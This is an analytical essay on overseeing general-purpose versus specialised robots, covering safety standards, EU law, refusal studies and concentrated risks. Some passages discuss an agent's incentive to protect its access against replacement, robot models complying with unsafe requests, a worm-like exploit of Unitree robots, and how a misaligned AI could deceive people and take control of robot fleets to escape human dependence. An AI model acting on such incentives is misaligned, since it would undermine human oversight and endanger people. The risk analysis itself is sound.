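| Who chooses the next task | The scheduler | The robot |

The robot is now an agent. Keeping its battery charged helps with both jobs, but over a year it would also do better if it kept its access to the shopping account and nobody replaced it in March. It might never act on these reasons to protect its access and its position, but the three-minute order gave it hardly any.

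A long-term goal gives a robot a reason to plan ahead, while memory and permissions determine how much it can do to carry out the plan. A warehouse robot that remembers which parts of the floor are slippery is a better service, but it still stops after each crate. If it also had a key to every door, it could do more damage in three minutes without becoming an agent. A household robot with a year-long goal but no memory would start every morning in an unfamiliar house and could hardly pursue the goal at all.

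The family could instead get its tidy house from bounded services. Each morning, a planning service looks at pictures of the rooms and lists 12 tasks, and the robot does them one by one, stopping after each. That comes to 4,380 tasks a year. If someone spends half a minute approving every task, the approvals take about 36 hours a year. Approving each day's list in one minute takes about six hours a year, and letting the planner send tasks directly takes no time. A tired parent would have good reason to skip the approvals, which illustrates the economic pressure Branwen describes.

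Failures push in the same direction. A robot that completes 99% of its tasks still fails about 44 times a year, and the system has to keep track of what remains undone, such as a blocked sink. The obvious solution is to let the planner keep notes, but a planner that keeps notes for a year and sends out tasks without approval is pursuing a long-term goal. The household then has an agent again, even though the robot still does one bounded task at a time. The same could be true in the warehouse if the scheduler is an AI system told by a manager to raise output over the next year.

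None of this depends on a human shape. A wheeled robot given the year-long job would be an agent even if it couldn't climb stairs. A program with no body could also do the job, by booking cleaners and ordering groceries. Families would rather give one instruction than 4,380, which is a good reason to expect agents in homes. Offices have the same reason to want agents for paperwork, which doesn't require moving around a building.

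## Overseeing general and specialised machines

Manufacturers have to work out how a machine could hurt somebody before they sell it. This is much easier for a robot that only moves crates than for one that keeps a whole house in order. The range of tasks a machine does also affects how well people can test it before use, watch it while it works and stop it when something goes wrong.

### From a welding arm to a household robot

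Safety engineers use much the same method for every machine. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which covers machinery, sets it out in steps:

1. Define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.
2. List the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
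5. Remove each hazard by design if possible. Otherwise, add protection such as a guard, and tell users about any risk that remains.

The manufacturer tests the result and goes through the steps again if a protective measure has created a new hazard.

Suppose the machine is an arm that welds car doors inside a fenced cell. It could hit or crush someone, and welding produces sparks, fumes and light that damages eyes. The fence, screens and an extractor deal with most of this, and a switch stops the arm when anybody opens the gate. One foreseeable misuse is climbing in to free a jammed part, so engineers also make sure nobody can restart the arm while a person is inside. The list of hazards and misuses may run to dozens of entries, but it is finite, and engineers can test each safety measure directly. They don't need to trust the arm's software much, because the fence protects people whatever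 the arm does.

Suppose the machine is a household humanoid that accepts any spoken request. Its body still has a finite list of hazards, such as falling over, trapping a finger or overheating its battery. The problem starts in step 1, because the intended use is whatever the owner asks for. If the robot can perform 20 actions and the house contains 300 objects, there are about 1.8 million requests of the form "put this in that" or "wipe this with that". Testing each one for a minute would take more than three years of nonstop work. There are over three trillion ways to combine two of these requests, and each new object the family buys adds more.

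Engineers can shorten this list by grouping similar hazards, such as everything sharp or everything hot. They can also limit the robot's force and speed, which reduces the harm from a collision during any task. But the danger often depends on the situation. Scissors are safe to hand to an adult but not to a toddler, and limits on force and speed don't prevent a robot from leaving a tea towel on a hot stove.

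The manufacturer could make the list of chores finite again by selling the robot with a fixed set of skills, such as Figure's separate policies for towels, toys and beds, and analysing each chore before releasing the skill for it. But the family could then ask only for those chores.

A human shape matters little here. A pair of arms on a table has the same open-ended list if it accepts any request. A humanoid that only carries baskets behind a barrier, as Digit does at Schaeffler, can go through nearly the same analysis as the welding arm.

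### Standards for robots

Manufacturers usually show that a machine is safe by following a published standard. The main one for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its 2025 edition is much more detailed than the 2011 edition, and requires more than 20 safety functions where the earlier one required just a few, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists cybersecurity among the additions.

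The first part of the standard (ISO, 2025) treats the robot as an incomplete machine because its hazards depend partly on the tool it holds and where it works. Engineers complete the analysis when they integrate the robot into a particular application and cell, which the second part covers. Nobody does this for a household humanoid, and its owner in effect completes the machine with each new request. The standard also does not apply to consumer products or to service robots in places open to the public.

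Robots that have to balance need different rules. According to a proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around. ISO is therefore preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces that keep the public out. It also keeps the list of hazards manageable by excluding dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, whereas a household robot would find it hard to avoid bleach and boiling water.

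| Robot | Main safety standard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Welding arm in a factory | ISO 10218 | New edition published in 2025 |
| Two-legged robot in a warehouse | ISO 25785 | Part 1 is a committee draft, and Part 2, on integration, will follow separately |
| Two-legged robot in a home | ISO 13482 (service robots) | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement in the approval phase |

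IEC 63682, another standard specifically for household robots, was also still a draft when BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) appeared in January. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a review of five ISO texts relevant to humanoids and other legged robots, none of which ISO had yet published. Researchers have not made up for the missing standards either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity.

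### What EU law requires

On 20 January 2027, the new machinery regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It defines a machine partly as having "a specific application", which a general robot may not have. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, its control system must not let it act "beyond its defined task and movement space." The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at any time, to record its software's safety-related decisions, and to keep those records for a year. An autonomous mobile machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, pets and obstacles that it could endanger.

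These rules suit a crate-moving robot well. How well they suit a household humanoid depends largely on how the manufacturer defines its task. Defining it as "housework" would rule out almost nothing, but "folding towels in the laundry room" would rule out most of what the owner bought it to do. If current technology does not allow a machine to meet every objective, the regulation requires the manufacturer to get as close as possible.

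The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as human oversight and accuracy. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from their direct scope. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, says manufacturers should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

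An article in Social Europe calls the change "so concerning" because workers can be seriously injured or killed when AI meant to protect them fails. The delay is only partly due to the change, since products that remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules also have until August 2028. But later legislation will now determine what machinery makers have to do.

Another gap particularly affects general robots. The machinery regulation applies its strictest assessment procedures to machine-learning systems that have "self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions. A manufacturer could use a conventional controller to limit force and detect people, and a separate general model to choose what the robot does. The general model might then fall outside those procedures, especially if its weights stay fixed after training, even though the choice of action can be the main hazard in a home.

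### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

Pressing the emergency stop on an industrial arm cuts the power, and spring-loaded brakes typically clamp the joints, so the arm stays where it is even if its software has crashed.

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without them it behaves at best like a pole standing on end. If its centre of mass is at height *h* and it starts with a small lean *θ*₀, the lean after *t* seconds is roughly

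*θ*(*t*) = *θ*₀ cosh(*t*/*τ*), where *τ* = √(*h*/*g*)

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For *h* = 0.9 metres, *τ* is about 0.3 seconds, so a lean of 2 degrees grows to 30 degrees in about one second. This assumes that the legs stay rigid. If the knees fold when the power goes off, the robot goes down sooner.

Stopping is harder when the robot is walking because it is already moving forward. To stop, it has to put a foot about *v*√(*h*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, where *v* is its speed. At one metre per second that is 30 centimetres, so the robot may have to take another step to stop, which it can't do if the power is cut.

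EU law leaves room for a robot to kneel or sit before its power goes off. An emergency stop must end the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger protective movements. Sitting down is one of the responses that Agility plans for Digit 5. But under the regulation, losing power must not create a hazard either, and a robot that loses power suddenly because a cable breaks has no time to kneel. Brakes would stop its knees from folding, but a rigid robot can still topple.

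A controlled stop also relies on more parts than a simple one. The motors, sensors and balance software all have to keep working, so the stop may fail if one of them caused the emergency. Running the balance controller on a separate system from the general model helps when the robot has chosen a dangerous action, but not when the balance controller is faulty. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most of this problem.

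Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for when a robot's authorisation to act is withdrawn. A welding arm may need only one or two, but a household robot needs more as its range of tasks grows. For example, it needs to put down a pan of hot oil but keep hold of a person it is helping out of bed.

Researchers have started to train this ability into robot models. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) aims to make a model stop a prohibited action and choose an alternative that suits the robot's current state. In one example, where the robot was prohibited from placing a bottle, a method called SAFI guided it to keep holding the bottle, while two other methods left the placement unfinished.

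### Do robot models refuse dangerous requests?

A fence protects people from a welding arm, which can't accept requests and so never needs to refuse one. A general robot can accept requests, so safety depends partly on the robot refusing harmful ones, and the evidence so far on whether it will is not reassuring.

In October 2026, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five unsafe requests. One was to stab a doll. The others sounded ordinary but were dangerous because of the objects involved, such as heating something that could explode. The researchers gave each model the same tasks through different interfaces, first in text and then in control of a simulated two-armed robot:

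| What the model did | Share of requests refused |
| --- | --- |
| Answered a user who asked for instructions | 73% |
| Described its plan after being told it controlled a robot | 84% |
| Wrote code for the robot, without camera images | 25% |
| Directed the robot's grippers using camera images | 19% |
| Did the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Directed each joint using camera images | 19% |

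Refusals did not rise when the models received the list of objects, which suggests that failure to identify the objects does not explain why they refused less when controlling the grippers. For three of the tasks, models with the list refused between 73% and 97% of the time in text but never when they controlled the grippers.

Six of the models then controlled the grippers of a real robot and refused 18% of 612 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had refused every request in text but refused none on the real robot. Three models also controlled the real robot joint by joint and refused 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% for the same three in simulation.

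Most of the refusals in the gripper trials involved the doll. The models refused in 70 of the 118 trials with the doll, but in only 8 of the 374 trials of the three tasks involving heat, electricity or water. Stabbing a doll looks violent but hurts nobody, so the models seemed to react more to the appearance of violence than to physical danger. Some refused because the doll might have been a real baby, which was a sensible precaution.

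Sun and colleagues found several reasons for the failures. The models often misidentified an object. Sometimes they named it correctly but did not work out what would happen. They never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in the 174 runs where they went ahead with heating a pressurised can. The models also rarely refused on safety grounds after starting a task. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came partway through, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been legible in the first image.

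The test has limits. Each task had only one wording, and another language model judged the simulated trials. Models may also refuse more often when a task looks like a test, in which case refusal rates in real use would be even lower. The test also covered only language models directing a robot, not models trained mainly on robot data.

*HazardArena* (2026) covers the latter kind, using Physical Intelligence's π0 on a single real arm. Researchers first trained it only on safe tasks, then gave it five closely matched unsafe ones, with 100 attempts at each. It completed 39.6% of the unsafe attempts and 46.0% of the safe ones, so the robot's lack of skill was mainly what protected people. When they added examples of refusal to the training, unsafe completions fell to 0.4%, while success at safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

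This suggests that developers can fix the problem for the kinds of request they have thought of, with little downside. It doesn't show that the model would refuse a new kind of dangerous request. The researchers also warn that a low completion rate alone is not evidence of refusal, because a robot may start a dangerous action and fail to finish it.

### People watching from a distance

When a robot can't judge a situation itself, a person can do so remotely. When 1X began taking orders for its home robot Neo in October 2025, it said owners could book an employee to steer the robot through a chore it had not yet learned. The company said owners would approve each session and could blur people in the video and mark areas off limits.

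The EU machinery regulation distinguishes supervising an autonomous mobile machine from steering it. A remote supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its movements and working area, at least indirectly. Where the regulation requires a supervisory function, the machine can't operate without it. Such supervision is a reasonable precaution in a factory, but in a home it could mean a camera view of the kitchen or bedroom whenever the robot is working, which would put safety in conflict with privacy.

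Specialised machines can threaten privacy too. In 2020, contract workers who labelled images from development versions of iRobot's vacuums shared some of the images online, including one of a woman on a toilet. But a vacuum can do its job with a limited view from floor level, while a robot built to do every kind of chore needs to see nearly everything.

Remote help also requires paid labour, and its cost depends on how quickly someone has to respond. Suppose each robot works for an hour on average before it needs help, each problem takes a person five minutes on average, and both times vary randomly. If one person looks after ten robots, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of nearly seven minutes. With five robots, the wait falls to about two minutes, but the operator is idle more than 60% of the time. At $20 an hour, the operator costs $2 per robot-hour with ten robots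 and $4 with five, compared with $20 if someone steers a single robot continuously.

Remote operators are better at getting a robot unstuck than at catching a dangerous action in time. A robot that can't find a sock can wait two minutes for help, but one holding a smoking pan needs it sooner. To prevent accidents, the operator would have to be watching before the robot asked for help, and people are bad at watching for rare events. The European Union tells machine designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration."

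### Many simple machines or one complicated one

A specialised machine is easier to check than a general-purpose one, but a large site may use many specialised machines. A hospital with 30 types of machine has 30 manageable hazard analyses, but also 435 pairs of types that might interfere with each other. For example, a floor cleaner might leave a wet patch just before a delivery robot comes round the corner with hot soup, and both machines could have passed every test.

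The EU's machinery rules cover only some of these interactions. Manufacturers must assess machines together when someone has arranged them to work as a whole, and an emergency stop on one must also stop any related equipment that would be dangerous to leave running. These requirements don't apply to two robots from different makers that happen to share a corridor. The hospital is responsible for its workplace, but it probably knows less about each robot than the makers do. Drexler warned of the same problem with bounded services.

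With a general model, researchers can concentrate on one system and study its failures in detail. A correction can reach every robot that uses the model, though a new fault can spread the same way. The experiment with π0 shows how much one round of training can change. Training meant to change one behaviour may also change others, so engineers have to repeat old tests after each update.

Showing that a robot rarely fails takes a lot of testing. If a robot completes *n* trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three of the five unsafe tasks in *HazardArena* had no completions in 100 attempts after refusal training, which is compatible with a completion rate of up to about 3%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 trials without a failure for each kind of task.

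Simulation can do some of this work. In the trials by Sun and colleagues, the six models refused 19% of requests in simulation and 18% on the real robot when they controlled the grippers. Text was a poor substitute for either, so a developer can't assume that a model that behaves well in a chat will be safe when it controls a robot.

Specialised machines are clearly easier to oversee today when an owner can describe the work in advance. When the owner can't do that, the most promising approach is probably to put a general model inside fixed limits that don't depend on its judgement. A simple controller, like the one for immediate dangers in *SafeGuard ASF*, could cap a home robot's force, keep it out of the nursery and stop it from touching the stove. The robot couldn't cook for the family, but engineers could test the stove rule almost as directly as they test the gate on a welding cell.

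## How each path concentrates risk

A rule that keeps a home robot away from the stove protects one family from one robot. Once thousands of robots are in use, other risks come from what they have in common. One fault could disable many of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Buyers could become dependent on a few suppliers. A few people could gain power over everyone else by controlling the robots. And a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use the robots to act in the physical world.

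Specialised machines often have a lot in common with each other, so replacing many specialised designs with one general-purpose robot wouldn't necessarily be worse on any of the four counts.

### One fault in 10,000 robots

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables it. The operator loses an average of 100 robots a year, whether the faults are independent or shared. If they are independent, the number will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, and a repair team can plan for that. If all the robots share the same fault, the operator loses none of them in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 in the remaining year.

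The operator could also divide the robots equally between five control systems whose faults are unrelated:

| Arrangement | Average loss per year | Chance of losing at least 2,000 in a year | Chance of losing all 10,000 in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every robot fails independently | 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Five systems, 2,000 robots each | 100 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
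| One system | 100 | 1% | 1% |

Using five systems makes bad years more common and disastrous years far rarer. This is worthwhile if the harm grows faster than the number of robots lost. A hospital can probably manage for a day without a fifth of its robots, but it might have to close wards if it lost them all.

The table doesn't show whether the surviving robots can do the work of the ones that are lost. If the five groups are specialised machines, losing one group stops a whole task, such as laundry, even if all the floor cleaners still work. If they are general robots running five rival models, the remaining 8,000 can do the most urgent 80% of the work. General bodies with rival models may therefore be the most resilient arrangement, although the owner would have to pay for the extra work of running five systems.

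A shared model also gets more testing. If that halves the fault rate, the average loss falls to 50 robots a year, but there is still a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing every robot. Operators can also install each update on a few hundred robots first. This catches faults that appear immediately, but not those that appear only when something unusual happens around the robot.

### Stranded robotaxis

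The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 was that kind of event. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they got through more than 7,000 that day. But their requests to remote staff for confirmation spiked, and the backlog left some cars waiting.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 cars entered that area between noon and 11 p.m., or about two stoppages per car. The company had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

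The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The city's emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

This could happen without the cars breaking down because they shared a small pool of remote staff. Such a pool works only if the machines usually need help at different times. Suppose one person looks after ten robots that each need five minutes of help an hour, for a total of 50 minutes of work. If a power cut doubles the requests, each hour brings 100 minutes of work, and after three hours the operator is two hours behind. The same event can also cut the robots off from help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025)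 notes that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights.

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped at once in Wuhan, some on elevated roads. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). *The day the robotaxis froze* (Tech Brew, 2026) reports some collisions but no reported injuries, and describes the reliance on central cloud systems as the underlying weakness.

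A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide. Companies whose cars had not failed could not expand their fleets either, so one company's failure may affect even rivals with unrelated software.

In both cities, the concentration of risk depended on how many robotaxis relied on the same staff or the same central system, and the cars' specialisation did not disperse that risk.

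### One flaw in two kinds of body

In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let a nearby attacker take complete control of several robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the flaw affected two humanoid models and two four-legged ones. An infected robot could infect other Unitree robots within wireless range without further human involvement. An attacker could also have stolen data from a robot and stopped its owner from installing new software.

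The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but Makris warned that an attacker might gain access to "an army of robots." British police in Nottinghamshire had begun testing one of the four-legged models. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May and went public after it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

The flaw affected both four-legged and humanoid robots because all of Unitree's models run built-in software derived from the same code, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws. A company that bought four-legged robots for patrols and humanoids for reception would have had the same weakness in both.

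### Second opinions from the same model

Sharing a model can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

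The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on it.
- The firm that chooses second does better on average if the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but both would do better if neither used it.

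A small example shows how. Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Errors follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for the firms' own rankings and 0.46 for the algorithm, a firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of a firm's new employee is then:

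| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| The algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms use it and get 6.18. If both had kept their own rankings, they would have got 6.21. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes, but when it puts the worst candidate in the top two, one of the firms is certain to hire that person. With separate rankings, the firm that chooses second makes an independent judgement.

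The loss here is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market. Most robots don't compete for the same candidates, so the result applies to them only loosely.

The point about fresh judgement applies better to bounded services, because they are supposed to check each other's work. If the checker runs on the same foundation model as the service it checks, it may repeat many of the same mistakes. In the earlier example of a job with 20 handovers, correcting only half the errors instead of nine out of ten lowers the success rate from 96% to about 82%. Drexler's suggestion of asking a rival service to criticise a plan therefore works best if the rival runs on a different model.

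### Who makes the robots

Chinese manufacturers built about 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to the IDC estimate that Sellers cites. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Chinese customers also bought about 78% of them. Other countries therefore do not yet depend on many of these robots. One company, AgiBot, had 35% of the world market. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites an estimate by another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, that AgiBot and Unitree together made about three-quarters of all humanoids.

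Specialised machines don't avoid this dependence. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts the country's annual production of industrial robots at 556,000. The International Federation of Robotics counts more than 600,000 installed in factories worldwide in 2025. The two figures may cover different years and define industrial robots differently, so they can't be used to calculate China's share reliably. Chinese companies also dominate the market for robot vacuums.

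On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made mobile robots. Wireless equipment needs FCC approval before it can go on sale in the United States. DW reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr wanted partly to secure "critical supply chains." IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) explains that the rule covers robots over about 2 kilograms that sense their surroundings, move along the ground and connect wirelessly. It applies to both humanoids and robot vacuums but exempts fixed industrial arms. Models that already had approval can stay on sale, and foreign makers can seek an exception by moving production to the United States.

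IDC estimated how far US shipments would fall below its earlier forecast if the rule lasted until 2030:

| Kind of robot | Shortfall in 2027 | Shortfall in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household cleaning | 4% | 18% |
| Professional and commercial | 29% | 43% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 58% |

Humanoids are the worst affected in this scenario, and buying American ones removes only part of the dependence on China. Figure, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics still rely on China for motors, actuators, batteries and rare earths, and IDC does not expect US-based makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028.

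A hardware shortage does damage slowly. If robots last five years and an owner has bought them at a steady rate, a complete embargo would shrink the fleet by about a fifth each year. But a supplier that runs the robots' software from its own cloud could stop all of them within a day.

It therefore helps to ask separately who makes the body and who makes the software. IDC expects more robot makers that want to keep selling in the United States to use software from independent American companies. Tennant's cleaning machines already run on such software, Brain Corp's BrainOS. Using American software could reassure American buyers who worry about China. But if many makers choose the same software company, their machines will share any weakness in its software, even if they're sold under different brand names.

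A buyer of general robots depends on the supplier for more tasks, all of which stop if the buyer can't get spare parts. But general robots could also make it easier to change supplier, because another company's humanoid might take over the same tasks in the same building. A specialised machine may have only one maker, and replacing it could mean changing the site again.

### Could one company get too far ahead?

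In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson gives reasons to doubt that advanced AI would concentrate power among very few. A company or an AI system could take over only if it gained a huge lead, and Hanson argues that innovation is rarely "lumpy" enough to produce one, because progress usually arrives in many small pieces. He reads Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks, since a service with a narrow job has little reason to take over anything.

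Drexler's critics think that one large system could take over many tasks because combining them would be more efficient. Hanson compares this fear to Marx and Engels's prediction that capitalism would leave a main monopolist in each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge. Economists have since found that firms gain from doing work themselves, rather than buying it from others, if the work needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

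Hanson would therefore start by removing other causes of large technology firms, such as the fixed costs of complying with regulation. But safety rules can add to those costs. If a robot maker has to run 30,000 trials for each kind of task, a large company can spread the cost over a million robots, while a start-up with 500 robots probably can't afford it.

Foundation models are the main evidence against Hanson's argument. In Matthew Barnett's invented example, nearly all the money goes into creating one general model that is then cheap to adapt to each task, which makes innovation extremely lumpy. Only a few companies could pay for such a model, but that still leaves more than one. The seven models that Sun and colleagues tested came from three rival developers.

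A lead in software also takes time to become physical power, because somebody has to build the robots, unless a company can update millions of robots already in use. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records that Hanson thought AI was at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning. His timeline now looks far too long, which is a reason to be less confident that there will be much warning. His argument about the size of firms does not depend on when AI arrives.

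### Coups and policing

A small group could seize power without owning a monopoly. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers, police officers and officials to carry out their orders, and enough refusals can stop a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. The paper describes three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that others then trust and use. A few people could have sole access to the most capable AI.

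General-purpose robots add to these dangers because an owner can give them new jobs. The instant re-skilling that RethinkX praises might turn a warehouse humanoid into a prison guard overnight, which no software update could do for a robot vacuum. Tesla aims to make about a million robots a year, while the US armed forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty. Most household robots would make poor soldiers, and armed drones can threaten people without looking human. But a million household robots would look like ordinary sales, whereas a government would notice someone buying a million armed drones.

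Preventing such misuse could also give some people too much power. A critic on the forum LessWrong applied this argument to Drexler's model. Drexler expects people to choose bounded services and defend themselves against dangerous agents, since nobody wants to be attacked by one. The critic replied that this arrangement would be stable only if almost nobody could build such an agent. Governments would then have to restrict who may develop AI and who may use the strongest services, and enforce this with intrusive surveillance. The people already in power would control both the surveillance and the services.

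Another participant answered that any plan to stop people from building dangerous AI would have this problem, which seems right. A world of general agents would need at least as much policing. Somebody else suggested restricting mainly the systems that control weapons, and thought that a robot helper as intelligent as a person would be safe enough if it could not access many resources. That is reasonable for one robot, but a million robots that share a model could together have access to many resources.

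Robots should be easier to police than software because they are made in factories and have to be shipped. The FCC's rule restricts which robot models can be sold, and enforcing it doesn't require inspecting homes, but it does much less to limit what a robot can do after its next update.

### Could an AI do without human workers?

Today, a misaligned AI that got rid of people would not last long, because people run power stations, mine metals, make computer chips and replace broken parts in data centres. An AI could still do enormous harm while it depended on people, and it could pay them to help it or deceive them into helping. But as long as it needs human labour, it has a reason to keep people alive and working.

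Robots would end the AI's dependence on people only if they could do every essential job. If keeping the AI running takes 1,000 different tasks and machines can do 990 of them, it still needs people for the other ten. Specialised machines usually take over the large, repetitive tasks first, leaving jobs such as finding a leak behind a cabinet or freeing a valve that jams once a year. General robots suit these jobs best, so they could remove the last of that dependence.

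They are a long way from doing so. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese humanoid maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans." A fleet of 100,000 robots would have to double ten times to reach about 100 million, or roughly 3% of the world's workforce. That would take a decade if the fleet doubled every year, and less if robots did much of the work of building new ones. But an AI would only need to replace the part of the workforce that supplied its power, chips and repairs.

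Specialised automation could also end AI's dependence on people. Chip factories already use purpose-built machines to move silicon wafers between processing steps, and an AI could design a machine for each of the remaining jobs. Normally, a specialised machine has to do enough work to cover its cost, so nobody would build one to fix a valve that jams once a year. An AI trying to become independent of people might build one even at a loss.

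But it would have to get those machines built and installed while people could still stop it, and a company that ordered hundreds of unprofitable machines would attract attention. Customers would buy general robots for ordinary reasons. So the general path would probably end the dependence sooner and with less warning.

The AI would also need control of the robots. A misaligned model that already ran millions of them would have that control without breaking into any systems. The robots would all share the model's flaws, which engineers call a common-mode failure, and they could also cooperate. Running the robots on rival models would reduce this risk if the models had different flaws, but developers train them on much of the same text and video, so they may share some flaws.

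A specialised body can limit what an AI does with it in a way that no software can undo. A robot arm bolted to the floor of a welding cell can't reach a power station, whichever model controls it. But a self-driving lorry is also specialised, and a hijacker could do far more damage with it than with a humanoid that folds towels.
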